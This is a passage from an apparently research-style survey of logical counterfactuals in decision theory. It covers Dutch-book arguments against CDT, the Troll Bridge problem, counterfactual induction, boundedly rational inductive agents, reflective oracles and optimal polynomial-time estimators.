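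Demski argues that rules of coherence don't narrow the range. Suppose the traders who believe the physical hypothesis have most of the money, and they keep the price of a share in what one-boxing would bring at 5 and the price of a share in what two-boxing would bring at 6. A logical trader buys the first share and sells the second. If the agent one-boxes and gets $10, the minimal rule moves the first price to 10. But the $10 also shows that the big box was full, so the physical traders conclude that two-boxing would have brought $11, and the second price rises to 11. The logical trader loses as much on the second share as it gained on the first.

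| Logical trader's gain or loss | Agent one-boxes | Agent two-boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Share bought at 5 in what one-boxing would bring | 10 − 5 = +5 | 0 − 5 = −5 |
| Share sold at 6 in what two-boxing would bring | 6 − 11 = −5 | 6 − 1 = +5 |
| Total if both bets stand | 0 | 0 |
| Total if the market cancels the bet on the untaken action | +5 | +5 |

On the physical hypothesis, the price for one-boxing always ends at 10 if the agent one-boxes and at 0 if it doesn't. The price for two-boxing always ends 1 higher. Trading on either price is therefore just a bet on what the agent will do. A trader can profit only by predicting the agent better than the market does, and knowing how the predictor works doesn't help with that.

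The last row of the table shows that if traders used conditional contracts instead, the logical trader would win $5 from the physical traders on every uncertain round. The cancellation that protected the dominant trader in the five-and-ten problem works against the wrong hypothesis here, because the agent does take each action some of the time.

*My Current Take on Counterfactuals* lists the physical hypothesis's survival as something to verify, and the comments on the post show that this depends heavily on the details of the market. One commenter points out that the physical traders also hold shares that no event will ever settle. Profits from these shares depend on their selling price, and many prices would be consistent. Demski replies that an attempt to show that the physical hypothesis would lose its money failed, but that a successful one would be very good news.

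Eisenstat once defended the agent's reluctance to learn. An agent that believes the physical hypothesis one-boxes only as an experiment. It may reasonably suspect that the predictor fills the box for experiments but would leave it empty if the agent one-boxed for the money. No amount of experimenting could rule this out. Demski agrees that nobody can learn in such a world, but doubts that the possibility justifies a method that also fails to learn in the ordinary Newcomb's problem.

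### A bet against one's own counterfactuals

Demski also argues that permissive CDT is too permissive, because a bookmaker can make a Dutch book against any agent whose counterfactual expectation for an action differs from its conditional expectation. A *Dutch book* is a series of bets that an agent accepts one by one, although together they lose money whatever happens. Demski first gave a version of the argument in *Dutch-Booking CDT* and tightened it in 2020.

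For example, an agent in the repeated Newcomb's problem may believe the physical hypothesis and assign a probability of one half to one-boxing. Its counterfactual expectation for one-boxing is then $5, but its conditional expectation is $10 because it knows that the predictor is perfect.

1. Before the choice, a bookmaker offers a bet that pays the agent's winnings minus $5 if the agent one-boxes, and is void otherwise. The agent values this with its ordinary conditional probabilities, at 1/2 × ($10 − $5) = $2.50. It pays $1 for the bet.
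2. As the agent chooses, the bookmaker offers to buy the bet back for 50 cents. The agent now uses its counterfactuals. If it one-boxes, it expects to win $5, so the bet would pay nothing and selling is better.
3. If the agent two-boxes, the bet is void and selling is better again.
4. The agent therefore sells in either case, and has lost 50 cents for nothing.

In general, let c be the counterfactual expectation for action a and e the conditional expectation. When the agent takes a, the bet pays U − c if e is larger and c − U if c is larger. The agent first values the bet at P(a) · |e − c|, which is positive, but values it at zero at the moment of choice. The bookmaker needs to know c, e and P(a), which the agent also knows, but not what the agent will choose.

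The argument's most criticized premise is that the agent gives the action a positive probability. A defender of CDT can reply that an agent that knows its own decision procedure knows what it will do. Its conditional and counterfactual expectations then agree about the action it takes, and it never pays for a bet on an action it is certain not to take. Demski accepts that the argument doesn't apply to such an agent, but thinks realistic agents are rarely certain of their choices. CDT is also supposed to apply to every agent, and an unsure agent that follows it accepts a loss.

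One critic asked where the positive probability comes from. It could come from forced exploration, where the agent controls only its preferred action and takes the other by accident with a small probability. If the agent prefers to two-box and sell the bet, it gives up the bet only when the bet is void anyway. When it one-boxes by accident, it may still hold the bet and collect on it, so it isn't certain to lose. Demski replied that CDT would still be recommending a Dutch book, even if exploration keeps this agent from following the recommendation.

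The argument also assumes that buying the bet doesn't change what the agent does next, which is doubtful because the bet is about the agent's own action. Demski suggests making the stakes so small, perhaps a thousandth of the original amounts, that they can't affect the choice unless the two actions are almost tied. Ordinary Dutch books also ignore any effect a bet has on the event being bet on, though Demski concedes that actions under one's own control may need different laws of probability.

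The argument also assumes that the agent learns nothing between the two offers. Some readers thought an agent could reasonably change its mind about the bet once it considers the action more closely. But the agent sells the bet whichever action it settles on, so it could have foreseen that it would not want the bet.

Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021) make a related argument in their journal article *Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists*. They describe a single choice in which following CDT loses money on average, then extend it to a Dutch book over several choices.

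These arguments support the claim that a rational agent's counterfactual expectations should equal its conditional ones. They don't show that an agent should use conditional expectations to decide, which is a stronger claim. Eisenstat, who had argued for something like permissive CDT, came to accept the weaker claim. Requiring the two kinds of expectation to be equal would exclude the physical hypothesis in the Newcomb example, but it would not help in ASP, where the agent has already computed the contents of the box and its conditional expectations favour two-boxing too.

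The rule is also weakest for rare actions, where the choice of reference predictor matters most. *Dutch-Booking CDT* notes that the possible loss is proportional to the probability of the action. If the agent in the example one-boxes with probability 0.01, its counterfactual expectation is 10 cents and its conditional expectation is still $10, but the bet is worth only 0.01 × $9.90, or about 10 cents. A logical inductor is allowed to lose a limited amount to any bookmaker, so an agent held to that standard could keep a large gap between the two expectations for a long time if the action is rare.

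Demski conjectures that curiosity will remove much of the gap between the two expectations. If they keep differing about an action, the agent has a reason to try it and find out which is right. A patient agent that isn't afraid of traps would then try the action often enough for the two to converge. An impatient agent, or one that suspects a trap, has no such reason to try it.

### Troll Bridge

If the two expectations should be equal, the simplest approach would be to compute only the conditional one, as EDT does. Demski calls this the *inferential theory*. To find out what would happen if it took an action, the agent adds the action to what it knows and sees what follows, as it would with a new observation. A proof-based agent does the same when it adds the action to its axioms.

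*Troll Bridge* is a thought experiment against this theory, described in a post of the same name by Demski, who credits the results to Eisenstat. An agent can cross a bridge or stay on its side. Crossing safely is worth +10, and staying is worth 0. If the agent crosses for a "dumb reason", a troll who lives under the bridge destroys the bridge, and the agent gets −10.

In the logical version, the troll destroys the bridge if the agent crosses and PA is inconsistent. The agent is proof-based and takes the action for which PA proves the highest payoff. PA proves that crossing brings −10, by an argument similar to Eisenstat's earlier derivation:

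1. Suppose PA proves that crossing brings −10, and suppose the agent crosses.
2. The agent would cross only if it had also found a proof that crossing brings 0 or +10.
3. PA can check the agent's computation, so it also proves that the agent crosses. It then proves two different payoffs, and is inconsistent.
4. The troll therefore destroys the bridge, and crossing brings −10.
5. So if PA proves that crossing brings −10, then crossing does bring −10. By Löb's theorem, PA proves it.

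The agent doesn't cross the bridge. This decision is defensible because an agent that acts only on proofs can't prove that PA is consistent, and so can't prove that the bridge is safe. One reader of the post also found the reasoning sane, because an agent that crosses must have proved that crossing is a good idea, and therefore that it is itself consistent, which only an inconsistent system can prove. Demski objects to the agent's certainty that the bridge would fall, when it ought to be unsure.

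An agent that weighs risks should do better. If it thought there was a 1% chance that the troll would destroy the bridge, crossing would be worth 0.99 × 10 − 0.01 × 10 = 9.8 on average. In the probabilistic version, the agent gives probability 0 to anything that PA refutes, and follows these instructions:

1. If P(cross) = 0, cross.
2. If P(stay) = 0, stay.
3. Otherwise, take the action with the higher conditional expectation, and stay if they are equal.

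The first two instructions are a chicken rule for probabilities. The troll destroys the bridge only if the agent crosses because of the first.

Suppose PA proves that crossing brings −10. Then "The agent crosses and gets something else" has probability 0, so the agent's expectation conditional on crossing is −10. This is worse than the 0 for staying, so the third instruction can't make the agent cross. If it crosses anyway, the first instruction must have made it cross, and the troll destroys the bridge. So crossing would again bring −10 if PA proved that it did, and by Löb's theorem PA does prove it. The agent stays, although it could have crossed safely.

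The agent's prior makes no difference. Even if the agent first thought the troll would almost certainly leave the bridge alone, the proof moves all the probability of crossing to the cases in which the bridge falls. The size of the loss doesn't matter either, because the agent would turn down the +10 even if a destroyed bridge meant losing only a millionth of a unit. Breaking ties by crossing doesn't help, because the troll can treat a tie as another dumb reason.

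Experience of crossing safely may not help the agent. Suppose an agent that uses a logical inductor and occasionally explores faces the bridge on every round, and the troll also punishes exploratory crossings. According to Demski, who doesn't give the proof for this case, the agent may cross safely for a long time, earning +10 each time, and then find the argument and stop crossing.

An agent that learns from rewards without any logical reasoning can also fail to cross if the troll punishes exploration, but it keeps crossing if it starts out optimistic. In *My Current Take on Counterfactuals*, Demski therefore counts a case as a real Troll Bridge only if the agent fails whatever its initial beliefs and an observer can see that it could simply have crossed. If the troll destroyed the bridge under everyone, that would be bad luck and wouldn't reveal a mistake.

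Demski compares the mistake to bad reasoning in chess. A player sees a way to force checkmate in four moves by putting the queen in danger. But the player reasons that only poor players endanger their queen, and that a poor player would bungle the next three moves, so the player rejects the winning move. The general belief about queens may be sound, but here the move looks poor only because the player uses that belief to predict poor play afterward.

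The chicken rule, which protects agents against spurious proofs in the five-and-ten problem, causes the difficulty in the probabilistic version. It gives an agent a bad reason to cross, and once crossing for a good reason is ruled out, crossing implies that the agent crossed for the bad one. Simply dropping the rule would allow spurious proofs again.

### Expectations that agree in fact

The two arguments seem to conflict. The Dutch book argument requires counterfactual expectations to equal conditional ones, but Troll Bridge shows that an agent that decides by its conditional expectations refuses to cross. Demski proposes to resolve the conflict by having the two expectations agree in fact but not under every supposition.

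Suppose an agent has separate counterfactual expectations, and they happen to be +10 for crossing and 0 for staying. We can rerun the argument with this agent:

1. Suppose PA proves that crossing brings −10. The agent's conditional expectation for crossing falls to −10.
2. Its counterfactual expectation doesn't have to follow the proof, and stays at +10.
3. The agent therefore crosses because crossing looks good. This is not a dumb reason, so the troll leaves the bridge alone, and crossing brings +10.

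Supposing that the proof exists no longer makes its conclusion true, so Löb's theorem can't be used to show that there is such a proof. Without the proof, the conditional expectation doesn't have to be low and can also be +10. The two expectations are then equal, so the bookmaker can't exploit a difference between them. They differ only if we suppose that PA proves something it doesn't.

The troll might respond by destroying the bridge whenever the agent's two expectations differ. Demski answers that this troll would punish any agent that didn't decide as an EDT agent does. Since an EDT agent doesn't cross, no agent could cross safely, and not crossing would be right.

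In this example, the two expectations agree only by stipulation. A full theory, which Demski calls *restrictive CDT*, would have to explain why they come to agree. Its rules should make the expectations converge wherever the agent gets good feedback, but not be so strict that a proof about crossing fixes the counterfactual value of crossing. As of 2021, Demski had not constructed such a theory.

Besides looking for further axioms, one could change the conditional contracts. Traders build these contracts from ordinary shares, so a proof that crossing brings −10 makes a contract on a safe crossing worthless. Demski suggests a contract that traders can only buy whole, and that pays out or returns the stake only after the agent has acted. A trader who trusts the proof could still bet against a safe crossing, but would win only if the agent crossed and the bridge fell. If the agent crosses safely,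 that trader loses money, and the market's estimate for crossing can stay at +10.

Such contracts would also let the logical hypothesis win in the Newcomb example. But the agent would probably need the chicken rule again, because the market cancels every bet on an action the agent never takes. Demski admits that the idea "sounds like a huge hack", and that the agent may still refuse to cross if the distribution of wealth among the traders is wrong. So its decision depends on the order of the traders, as in the five-and-ten problem.

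### How much logic can the counterfactuals obey?

A commenter on *My Current Take on Counterfactuals* argued that separating counterfactuals from PA only moves the problem. Let X be the system in which the agent reasons about counterfactuals, and suppose the troll destroys the bridge if X is inconsistent. If X follows the same rules as PA, the argument works with X in place of PA, and the agent again proves that crossing is fatal. Demski called this a serious concern. The reply was that X should be very weak, so that counterfactuals can violate logic. A weak X permits crossing, but it doesn't show that refusing to cross is irrational, and Demski had no rule that would show this.

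Even the minimal rule partly ties counterfactuals to proofs. Suppose an agent crosses only after proving the counterfactual "if I crossed, I would get +10." Under the rule, this counterfactual and the fact of crossing together imply a payoff of +10. So the agent has also proved the ordinary implication that crossing brings +10, and the logical version of Troll Bridge applies as before.

Coherence allows a wider range of counterfactuals for an agent that relies on estimates. If the agent has proved that crossing brings −10, then "I cross" and "if I crossed, I would get +10" can't both be true, so their probabilities add up to at most 1. The agent can give the counterfactual a probability of 0.9 only if it gives crossing a probability of at most 0.1. It would then cross while expecting not to. This is coherent, but a theory with many more rules could easily make it impossible.

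Another approach is to loosen the connection between beliefs and proofs. Löb's theorem applies to an agent that uses an ordinary logical inductor because traders can profit without risk by betting on a proved sentence, and they do so until its price reflects the proof. In one variant, each trader can make only a limited number of bets. The market may then keep assigning a low probability to the bridge falling despite a proof that it will, so the agent may cross and the argument fails. Demski finds this approach interesting but unprincipled, because making prices follow proofs more closely would improve the agent's beliefs but worsen its decision.

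Vanessa Kosoy questioned whether the agent needs to respect proofs at all. Kosoy and Alex Appel developed *infra-Bayesianism*, which the podcast AXRP (2021) describes as a modification of Bayesian decision theory for environments that the agent may be unable to consider, or that may simulate what the agent will do. Demski had written that infra-Bayesian agents don't respect logic in the way a meaningful solution to Troll Bridge requires, and Kosoy asked for a simple case in which such an agent would fail for that reason.

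Demski had none, and said that the complaint was different. Without an agent that respects proofs, it isn't clear how to pose an interesting Troll Bridge problem. Infra-Bayesian agents might handle the bridge well by discarding every hypothesis that does badly there, but that wouldn't explain what the correct reasoning is. Kosoy suggested studying the problem with an infra-Bayesian version of provability logic, but didn't predict the result.

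Kosoy also objected to judging beliefs by whether traders could exploit them. If the agent's environment offers no such trades, it is unclear why the agent should care about being exploitable. Kosoy thought the standards for beliefs should come from what helps an agent achieve its goals. The objection also counts against the Dutch book argument, since few agents are ever offered bets on their own choices. Demski agreed that this was a weakness, but thought exploitation arguments had led to too many attractive principles to be abandoned, and hoped to connect them to practical success.

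Demski's post described the problem of counterfactuals as "mostly settled", apart from the mathematics, but Demski later wished for a more modest wording. Another commenter has since outlined a theory in which the agent supposes that a given part of a program had a different value. According to the outline, such an agent would cross the bridge, and its conditional and counterfactual expectations would agree if it also explored. The commenter had not fully formalised the theory, found that its answer to Newcomb's problem depends on how the problem is written, and had no account of how an agent would learn such counterfactuals from experience.

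## Do other learning methods depend less on the chosen predictor?

A logical inductor can put almost any value on an action the agent never takes, because the market cancels every contract conditional on that action. Researchers have tried both settling these contracts without waiting for the agent to act and building agents that don't need them.

### Bets inside an impossible world

*Counterfactual induction* combines a market like a logical inductor's with the idea that good counterfactuals have short proofs. Each imagined world A is a finite list of suppositions, and the market gives each sentence φ a price P_A(φ) in that world. In the five-and-ten problem, A might consist of "the agent outputs 10" and the definition of the payoff. The suppositions may contradict each other, as long as the rules for "and", "or" and "not" aren't enough to derive the contradiction.

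A theorem prover works through all proofs and records how quickly each list of sentences leads to a contradiction. These lengths limit the value V_A(φ) at which the market settles bets. Roughly,

V_A(φ) ≤ (length of the shortest contradiction from A and φ) / (length of the shortest contradiction from A alone).

Suppose the agent in fact outputs 5, and deriving a contradiction from A takes 1,000 symbols because the proof has to run the agent's program. Adding "the payoff is 0" contradicts the definition of the payoff within 20 symbols, so this sentence has a value of at most 0.02. The values of a sentence and its negation must add up to 1, so "the payoff is not 0" has a value of at least 0.98. If the prover hasn't yet found a contradiction from A, it can use the proof length it has searched so far instead of 1,000, and the limit tightens as the search continues.

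According to *Counterfactual Induction (Algorithm Sketch, Fixpoint Proof)*, a bet against φ in world A pays P_A(φ) − V_A(φ). If a wealthy trader held the price of "the payoff is 0" near 1, anyone who bet against that sentence would gain about 0.98 per share. The wealthy trader would lose its money even though the agent never took the 10, so the market could correct this mistake without exploration.

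The values don't have to behave like probabilities. Suppose exactly one of four events must happen, and every list of one, two or three of them is worth 1/2. Each event is on three of the four three-event lists, so if the market priced those lists as probabilities, their prices would add up to 3. Their values add up to 2, so a trader who bet on all four lists at those values would gain 1. The market therefore requires only that the price of "φ or ψ" be no higher than the sum of the prices of φ and ψ. It can be lower than the sum even when φ and ψ exclude each other.

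The main theorem is that, whatever the traders' strategy, some prices obey the market's rules and leave the traders with no profit under any permitted valuation. The proof uses Kakutani's fixed-point theorem, which gives conditions under which an adjustment process has a point where it can stay. The proof assumes that suitable valuations exist, and it does not show which of a logical inductor's good properties carry over. There is no theorem yet about how an agent using such a market would choose.

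The theorem prover is now part of the reference predictor. In Eisenstat's example, PA has a short proof that action 1 yields 0. If A contains the relevant axioms of PA, "action 1 yields 10" quickly leads to a contradiction and gets a low value. If A also contains the axiom that PA is consistent, "action 1 yields 0" leads to a contradiction even faster and gets the low value instead. Changing how the prover measures proofs can also change the values, as it can for the valuation in *Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals Revisited*.

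Prices can also still depend on which traders have the most money. Suppose φ is a claim about a distant digit of pi, and neither φ nor its negation makes the contradiction from A any shorter. Then both have an upper limit of 1, and any two values that add up to 1 are allowed until the prover learns more.

### Traders that receive the action as an input

*Training Garrabrant inductors to predict counterfactuals* (Benson-Tilsen) describes a scheme with a separate set of probabilities for each action. In each round, the market gives every trader a possible action, such as taking the 10, and combines the traders' bets into a forecast of what would happen if the agent took it. It then does the same for taking the 5. The agent takes the action with the higher expected utility. Calculating expected utility this way doesn't require dividing by the action's probability, so an unlikely action causes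 no numerical problems.

To decide how much money each trader has, the agent recomputes what earlier agents in the sequence chose. It scores only the traders' forecasts for those choices. The market's guarantee therefore covers only the forecasts for actions that agents took.

Each trader is a single program that covers all actions, so it can apply a pattern learned from one action to another. If it has learned that the payoff is a tenth of the number chosen, it will forecast 1 for the 10 even if every earlier agent took the 5. But another trader might forecast 0.5 for the 5 and 0 for the 10. As long as the agents take the 5, the two traders have equally good records, and if the second started with much more money, the agents will keep taking the 5. Benson-Tilsen expects the scheme to suffer from spurious counterfactuals and offers it as a baseline. Giving simpler traders more money might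 favour the general pattern, but the designer would then be choosing the traders' wealth for that purpose.

### Testing a promise

*A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer, 2023) leaves the rewards of untaken actions undefined. Its agent faces a series of decisions. For each one, the agent estimates its reward and then receives a reward between 0 and 1. It also consults *hypotheses*, which are programs that recommend an option and promise a reward for taking it.

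The agent is a *boundedly rational inductive agent* (BRIA) if it meets two conditions:

1. It does not overestimate. The average of its estimates minus its rewards must, in the long run, be at most zero.
2. It *covers* every hypothesis in a given class. If a hypothesis promises more than the agent's own estimate on infinitely many rounds, the agent must keep testing it by following its recommendation. The hypothesis's record, which is the sum of rewards minus promises over the tests, must fall without limit on the rounds when the agent rejects it.

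The table shows how three hypotheses would do for an agent that nearly always chooses the 5 in the five-and-ten problem and estimates its reward at 0.5.

| Recommendation | Promise | Reward in a test | Record after ten tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take the 5 | 0.8 | 0.5 | −3 |
| Take the 10 | 0.9 | 1 | +1 |
| Take the 10 | 0 | No test required | None |

The agent can reject the promise of 0.8 for the 5 because the record gets worse with every test, but it can't keep rejecting the promise of 0.9 for the 10, whose record improves. Its estimate must therefore be at least 0.9 from some round onwards. To avoid overestimating, it must also earn at least 0.9 on average, which means taking the 10 on at least 80% of rounds. If a hypothesis promises exactly 1 for the 10, its record stays at zero, so the agent can't keep rejecting that hypothesis either, and its share of rounds with the 10 must approach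 100%.

A pessimistic hypothesis has no influence here. Unlike Garrabrant's dominant trader, a hypothesis can only promise a reward for the action it recommends, so it cannot lower the agent's estimate for another action. A promise of 0 never exceeds the agent's estimate.

Leaving the rewards of untaken options undefined also avoids a contradiction. Suppose one option always gives a reward of 1/2, and a second gives 1 if the agent's program chooses the first option and 0 otherwise. A deterministic agent could not know both rewards and take the better option, because whichever it chose, the other would give more. A BRIA only needs to consider what it receives when it takes each option, which is 1/2 for the first and 0 for the second, so it learns to take the first on nearly every round. A standard that compared its rewards with those of the untaken option would count a loss of 1/2 each time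 it took the first option.

More generally, suppose the agent can quickly identify an option that gives a reward of at least L whenever the agent takes it. Then a BRIA that covers all efficient hypotheses receives an average reward of at least L in the long run. If the predictor in Newcomb's problem is reliable, the BRIA therefore takes one box, as EDT recommends. It also learns to value a bet on an unpredictable digit of pi at its average payoff, even though the digit is a mathematical fact.

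Oesterheld and colleagues construct a BRIA by auctioning each decision. Each hypothesis bids the reward it promises, or all its money if it has less. The highest bidder chooses the action, pays its bid and receives the reward. Hypotheses also get a small allowance, so that one with no money left can bid again. In one scheme, the ith hypothesis on the list receives 1/(n · i²) on round n. Each hypothesis's total allowance then grows without bound, while the average paid out per round goes to zero. Except in trivial cases, no BRIA can be computed as quickly as the efficient hypotheses in its own class, so the agent needs slightly more computing time than the hypotheses it covers.

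The order of the list can still cause a very long delay. Suppose the first nine hypotheses recommend the 5 and the first of them correctly promises 0.5, while the tenth recommends the 10. After n rounds, the tenth has received a total allowance of (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/n)/100. It needs more than 0.5 to win an auction, and it takes about 3 × 10²¹ rounds to accumulate that much. The agent takes the 5 until then, even though the theory guarantees that it eventually learns to take the 10. A different allowance could shorten the wait, but the designer would have to choose it.

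The guarantee also depends on actions having no lasting effects. A BRIA aims only at the reward for the current decision, and if a hypothesis keeps predicting high rewards for a disastrous action, the agent has to keep testing that hypothesis. Oesterheld and colleagues conjecture that one could build a BRIA from a logical inductor with random or pseudorandom exploration. But they don't want rationality to require randomising, because an agent that randomises to minimise regret may get a lower reward.

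### Two learners in the same game

When two BRIAs play each other, they can no longer learn a fixed payoff for each action by testing it. In the Prisoner's Dilemma with the same payoffs as before (2 each if both cooperate, 1 each if both defect, and otherwise 3 for the defector and 0 for the cooperator), each player can guarantee itself at least 1 by defecting. Each BRIA must therefore average at least 1 in the long run, provided its hypotheses include the simple ones that always recommend one action. (Dividing the payoffs by 3 puts them in the required range.)

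The *folk theorem* in *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* shows that other outcomes are possible. For any mixture of outcomes that gives both players more than they can guarantee themselves, some pair of BRIAs will settle on a mixture as close to it as one likes. Both may cooperate almost always and get nearly 2 each, or both may defect on 99% of rounds and cooperate on the rest, averaging 1.01 each. The payoffs can also be unequal. If both cooperate on 60% of rounds and only the first player defects on the rest, the first averages 2.4 and the second 1.2.

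Cooperation can last even when a hypothesis recommends defecting and promises 3. The agent has to test this promise. If the opponent also defects on the test rounds, the agent gets only 1, so the hypothesis's record falls by 2 each time and the agent can keep rejecting the promise and cooperating. If the opponent cooperated on those rounds, the promise would hold and the agent couldn't keep rejecting it. So what the agent learns about defecting depends on what the opponent does during the tests, much as the value of exploring in Newcomb's problem depends on whether the predictor foresees the exploration.

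The theorem applies to any two sets of hypotheses, so giving the agents more or better hypotheses doesn't narrow this range. Two pairs of BRIAs can cover the same hypotheses and still end up at opposite ends of the range because they run their tests on different rounds. A rich enough set of hypotheses determines an agent's long-run average reward when each action has a fixed reward, but not in a game, where the schedule of tests becomes part of the reference predictor.

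The range includes outcomes that many other learning rules exclude. Oesterheld and colleagues note that agents trained to minimise regret necessarily end up defecting in the Prisoner's Dilemma. Each BRIA cares only about its current reward, so the BRIAs' cooperation doesn't depend on the familiar threat of punishment in later rounds.

### Oracles that know about themselves

If two programs predict each other exactly, each may have to finish before the other can start. A *reflective oracle* is an imaginary device that removes this circularity. One can ask it whether a program outputs 1 with probability greater than p, even if the program itself consults the oracle. The oracle answers yes if the probability is higher than p and no if it is lower, and may answer at random if the two are equal. *Reflective Oracles* (Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano, 2015) uses this device to develop a game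 theory in which players are ordinary parts of the world.

Because the oracle can answer at random, it can handle programs that do the opposite of what it predicts. Suppose a program queries the oracle about whether the program will output 1 with probability greater than one half, then outputs 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if it is no. A definite answer would be wrong either way. If the oracle answers yes half the time, the program outputs 1 with probability exactly one half, and the oracle is allowed to answer at random in that case.

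Now suppose the program does what the answer implies, outputting 1 after a yes and 0 after a no. If the oracle always answers yes, the program always outputs 1, so the answer is correct. Always answering no is also correct, and so is answering yes exactly half the time. The program's text doesn't determine which of these three fixed points the oracle uses. Similarly, if two drivers only want to keep to the same side of the road, one oracle may have them both keep left and another may have them both keep right. Someone who reasons with a reflective oracle has to choose which oracle to use, even though every reflective oracle answers all questions consistently.

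*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* extends this kind of fixed point to agents that learn. Each agent predicts with a weighted mixture of possible universes, some of which contain agents that use the same mixture. Such a predictor exists for a given set of starting weights w, so an agent can consider that others might reason as it does. But w is still a choice, and agents with different weights can expect different results from an action nobody has tried.

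### Choosing a counterfactual by its payoff

Stiennon's later proposal uses a reflective oracle to let the agent know the overall distribution of its observations, actions and rewards, including the effects of its own reasoning. The agent assigns an expected utility to each action and takes the one with the highest value. With a small probability ε, the environment overrides this choice and picks an action at random.

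The agent's observation contains information about a hidden fact and about whether an override is coming. The agent uses the observation to estimate the hidden fact, forgets the observation but keeps the estimate, and then conditions on an action. The hidden fact is independent of the override, so every action still has positive probability and all the conditional expectations are defined. If the agent conditioned on the whole observation instead, some actions might have probability zero.

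There is more than one way to separate the hidden fact from the rest. Suppose someone guesses heads and a coin lands tails, and we ask whether they would have been right if they had guessed tails. They would have been if we hold the coin fixed. But we could instead hold fixed the fact that the guess and the coin differ, in which case the coin would have landed heads and they would still have been wrong. The joint probabilities of guesses and coin flips don't favour either answer, and a logical inductor supplies only such probabilities, so it doesn't favour either answer.

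Stiennon's agent picks the separation with the highest expected utility, as calculated in advance. For example, an agent that can see the coin and is paid for a correct guess can win every time by holding the coin fixed. If it held the mismatch fixed, it would think its guess made no difference and expect to be right only half the time. So it holds the coin fixed, which is the causal answer, without having been told what causes what.

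Stiennon shows that the agent achieves the highest utility available in this family of problems, apart from the utility lost to overrides. When there is no override, its expectation for the action it takes is wrong by less than 4√ε times the maximum utility, with probability at least 1 − √ε. If ε is 0.0001, the error is below 4% of the maximum utility at least 99% of the time. The bound doesn't cover the expectations for the other actions.

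To compare two separations, the agent has to ask what would happen if it used each one, which is another counterfactual. Stiennon evaluates this counterfactual by treating the agent as a program and running it with a different separation. This requires someone to have already marked which part of the program to vary. The method also fails in some familiar cases. Stiennon expects the agent to refuse to cross in a version of Troll Bridge, and the agent doesn't pay in counterfactual mugging.

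### When good estimates must agree

*Optimal Polynomial-Time Estimators* (Kosoy, 2016) comes closest to removing the choice of predictor, by proving that the best efficient estimates are essentially unique. It opens with the number on a car's licence plate, 7614829. Someone with a minute to think can check that it isn't divisible by 2, 3 or 5, and combine this with the overall frequency of primes to get a probability of a little over 20% that it is prime. The number is not prime, since it equals 271 × 28,099. Kosoy asks when such a probability is the right one for a reasoner with limited time.

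The theory considers a whole distribution of questions instead of a single one. An estimator is a program that runs in polynomial time and gives each question a number. It is optimal if no other efficient estimator has a noticeably lower average squared error. Two optimal estimators must nearly agree, because otherwise one could improve on both by averaging them. If the estimators are P₁ and P₂, the error of their average is

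½ · (error of P₁) + ½ · (error of P₂) − ¼ · E[(P₁ − P₂)²].

If one predictor gave 0.2 and the other gave 0.6 on every question, and their errors were equal, averaging their predictions would reduce the error by 0.04, so neither predictor would have been optimal.

Kosoy also proves a uniqueness theorem for conditional estimates. Suppose we draw programs at random from some family and want to estimate the probability that a program receives $10 given that it outputs 10. Any two optimal estimators must nearly agree about the programs that output 10. Under a further assumption, they must also nearly agree about the programs that output 5. If they didn't, their disagreement would quickly indicate that a program outputs 5, and one could use it to improve on the best efficient estimate of which programs output 10. The estimates therefore give a definite answer even when the condition is false, whereas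 ordinary logic would allow any answer.

The further assumption is that the estimated probability p of the condition doesn't get too small. By the argument, the average of p · (P₁ − P₂)² is at most some small number δ. If p is always at least c, the average of (P₁ − P₂)² is at most δ/c. With δ = 0.0001 and c = 0.1, this bound is 0.001, so the estimators nearly agree. If c is instead 0.0001, the bound is 1, which allows any disagreement between two probabilities.

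So the theorem covers programs whose output is hard to predict, but not an agent that has learned that it will almost certainly take the 5. If c shrinks, δ has to shrink faster for the limit to be useful. Exploration could keep c from shrinking, but with its usual drawbacks.

Optimal estimators don't always exist, either. Every problem has one if the program may use a short string of precomputed advice, but that advice may be impossible to compute, and some problems have no optimal estimator without it. Kosoy constructs one for problems where sample questions can be generated efficiently along with roughly correct answers. The construction tries all short programs on the samples and keeps the one with the smallest squared error.

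Even when an optimal estimator exists, it is unique only for a given distribution of questions and a given limit on computing time. With more time, the estimate for 7614829 moves to zero. The distribution matters because an estimator can be optimal despite large errors on questions that rarely come up. An agent that wants to estimate its own payoff must treat its program as a typical member of some family, perhaps all programs of a certain length or all programs written to maximise money. The estimates can differ between families, and the theorem applies only once a family has been chosen.

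## Is there one correct predictor to use?

Kosoy's theorem shows that the best estimates are nearly unique once someone has chosen a family of questions and a limit on computing time. It doesn't address whether any of those choices is correct. If there were a fact about what the agent would have received for taking the $10, the correct predictor would be the one that comes closest to that fact. Some researchers deny that there is such a fact, and others think the puzzle comes from describing the agent in too much detail.

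### No fact about the untaken action

Jessica Taylor, a co-author of *Reflective Oracles*, imagines a robot that learns that its source code is A. It chooses between actions X and Y and takes X. Later it runs A on the same observations and finds that A outputs X. The robot had thought it could take Y, but there is no consistent world in which A, run correctly, outputs Y on those observations.

According to *counterfactual nonrealism*, there is no fact about what would have happened if the robot had taken Y. There are only the actions it takes and the observations it receives. Before it acts, it doesn't know what it will do, so it can work out what follows from each action and compare the results. The main argument for this view is that it explains choice without appealing to impossible worlds. Nobody has a good account of such worlds, and one may not exist, because reasoning about an impossible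 world for long enough always leads to a contradiction.

Taylor accepts that this leads to a kind of relativism, in which an action may be possible from one perspective and ruled out from another. The robot's conditionals are useful only until it computes its output, because after that every implication about the other action is true. This relativism makes it hard for one agent to judge whether another chose well, since the two may know different things and accept different conditionals.

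Critics answer that the two perspectives aren't equal, because the agent that knows more is more right. This is a good reply about what the robot will do, but it is less convincing about the action the robot doesn't take. Two predictors studied program A at the start of this report. The one that had run A had no expectation for the output 10, while the less informed one gave the sensible answer. The better-informed predictor could set aside its knowledge of the output, but then it would have to decide what else to set aside.

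Demski objected that a nonrealist should use conditional probabilities instead of logical implications, because implications can mislead an agent that chooses its responses in advance. In the *happy dance problem*, someone has an even chance of receiving money and is 99% likely to dance if it arrives. They evaluate the policy "if the money arrives, I don't dance" by conditioning on it as an implication. The implication is true if no money arrives (probability 0.5) or if money arrives and they don't dance (probability 0.005). The probability of money given the implication is therefore 0.005/0.505, or about 1%, so deciding not to dance seems to make the money unlikely to arrive.

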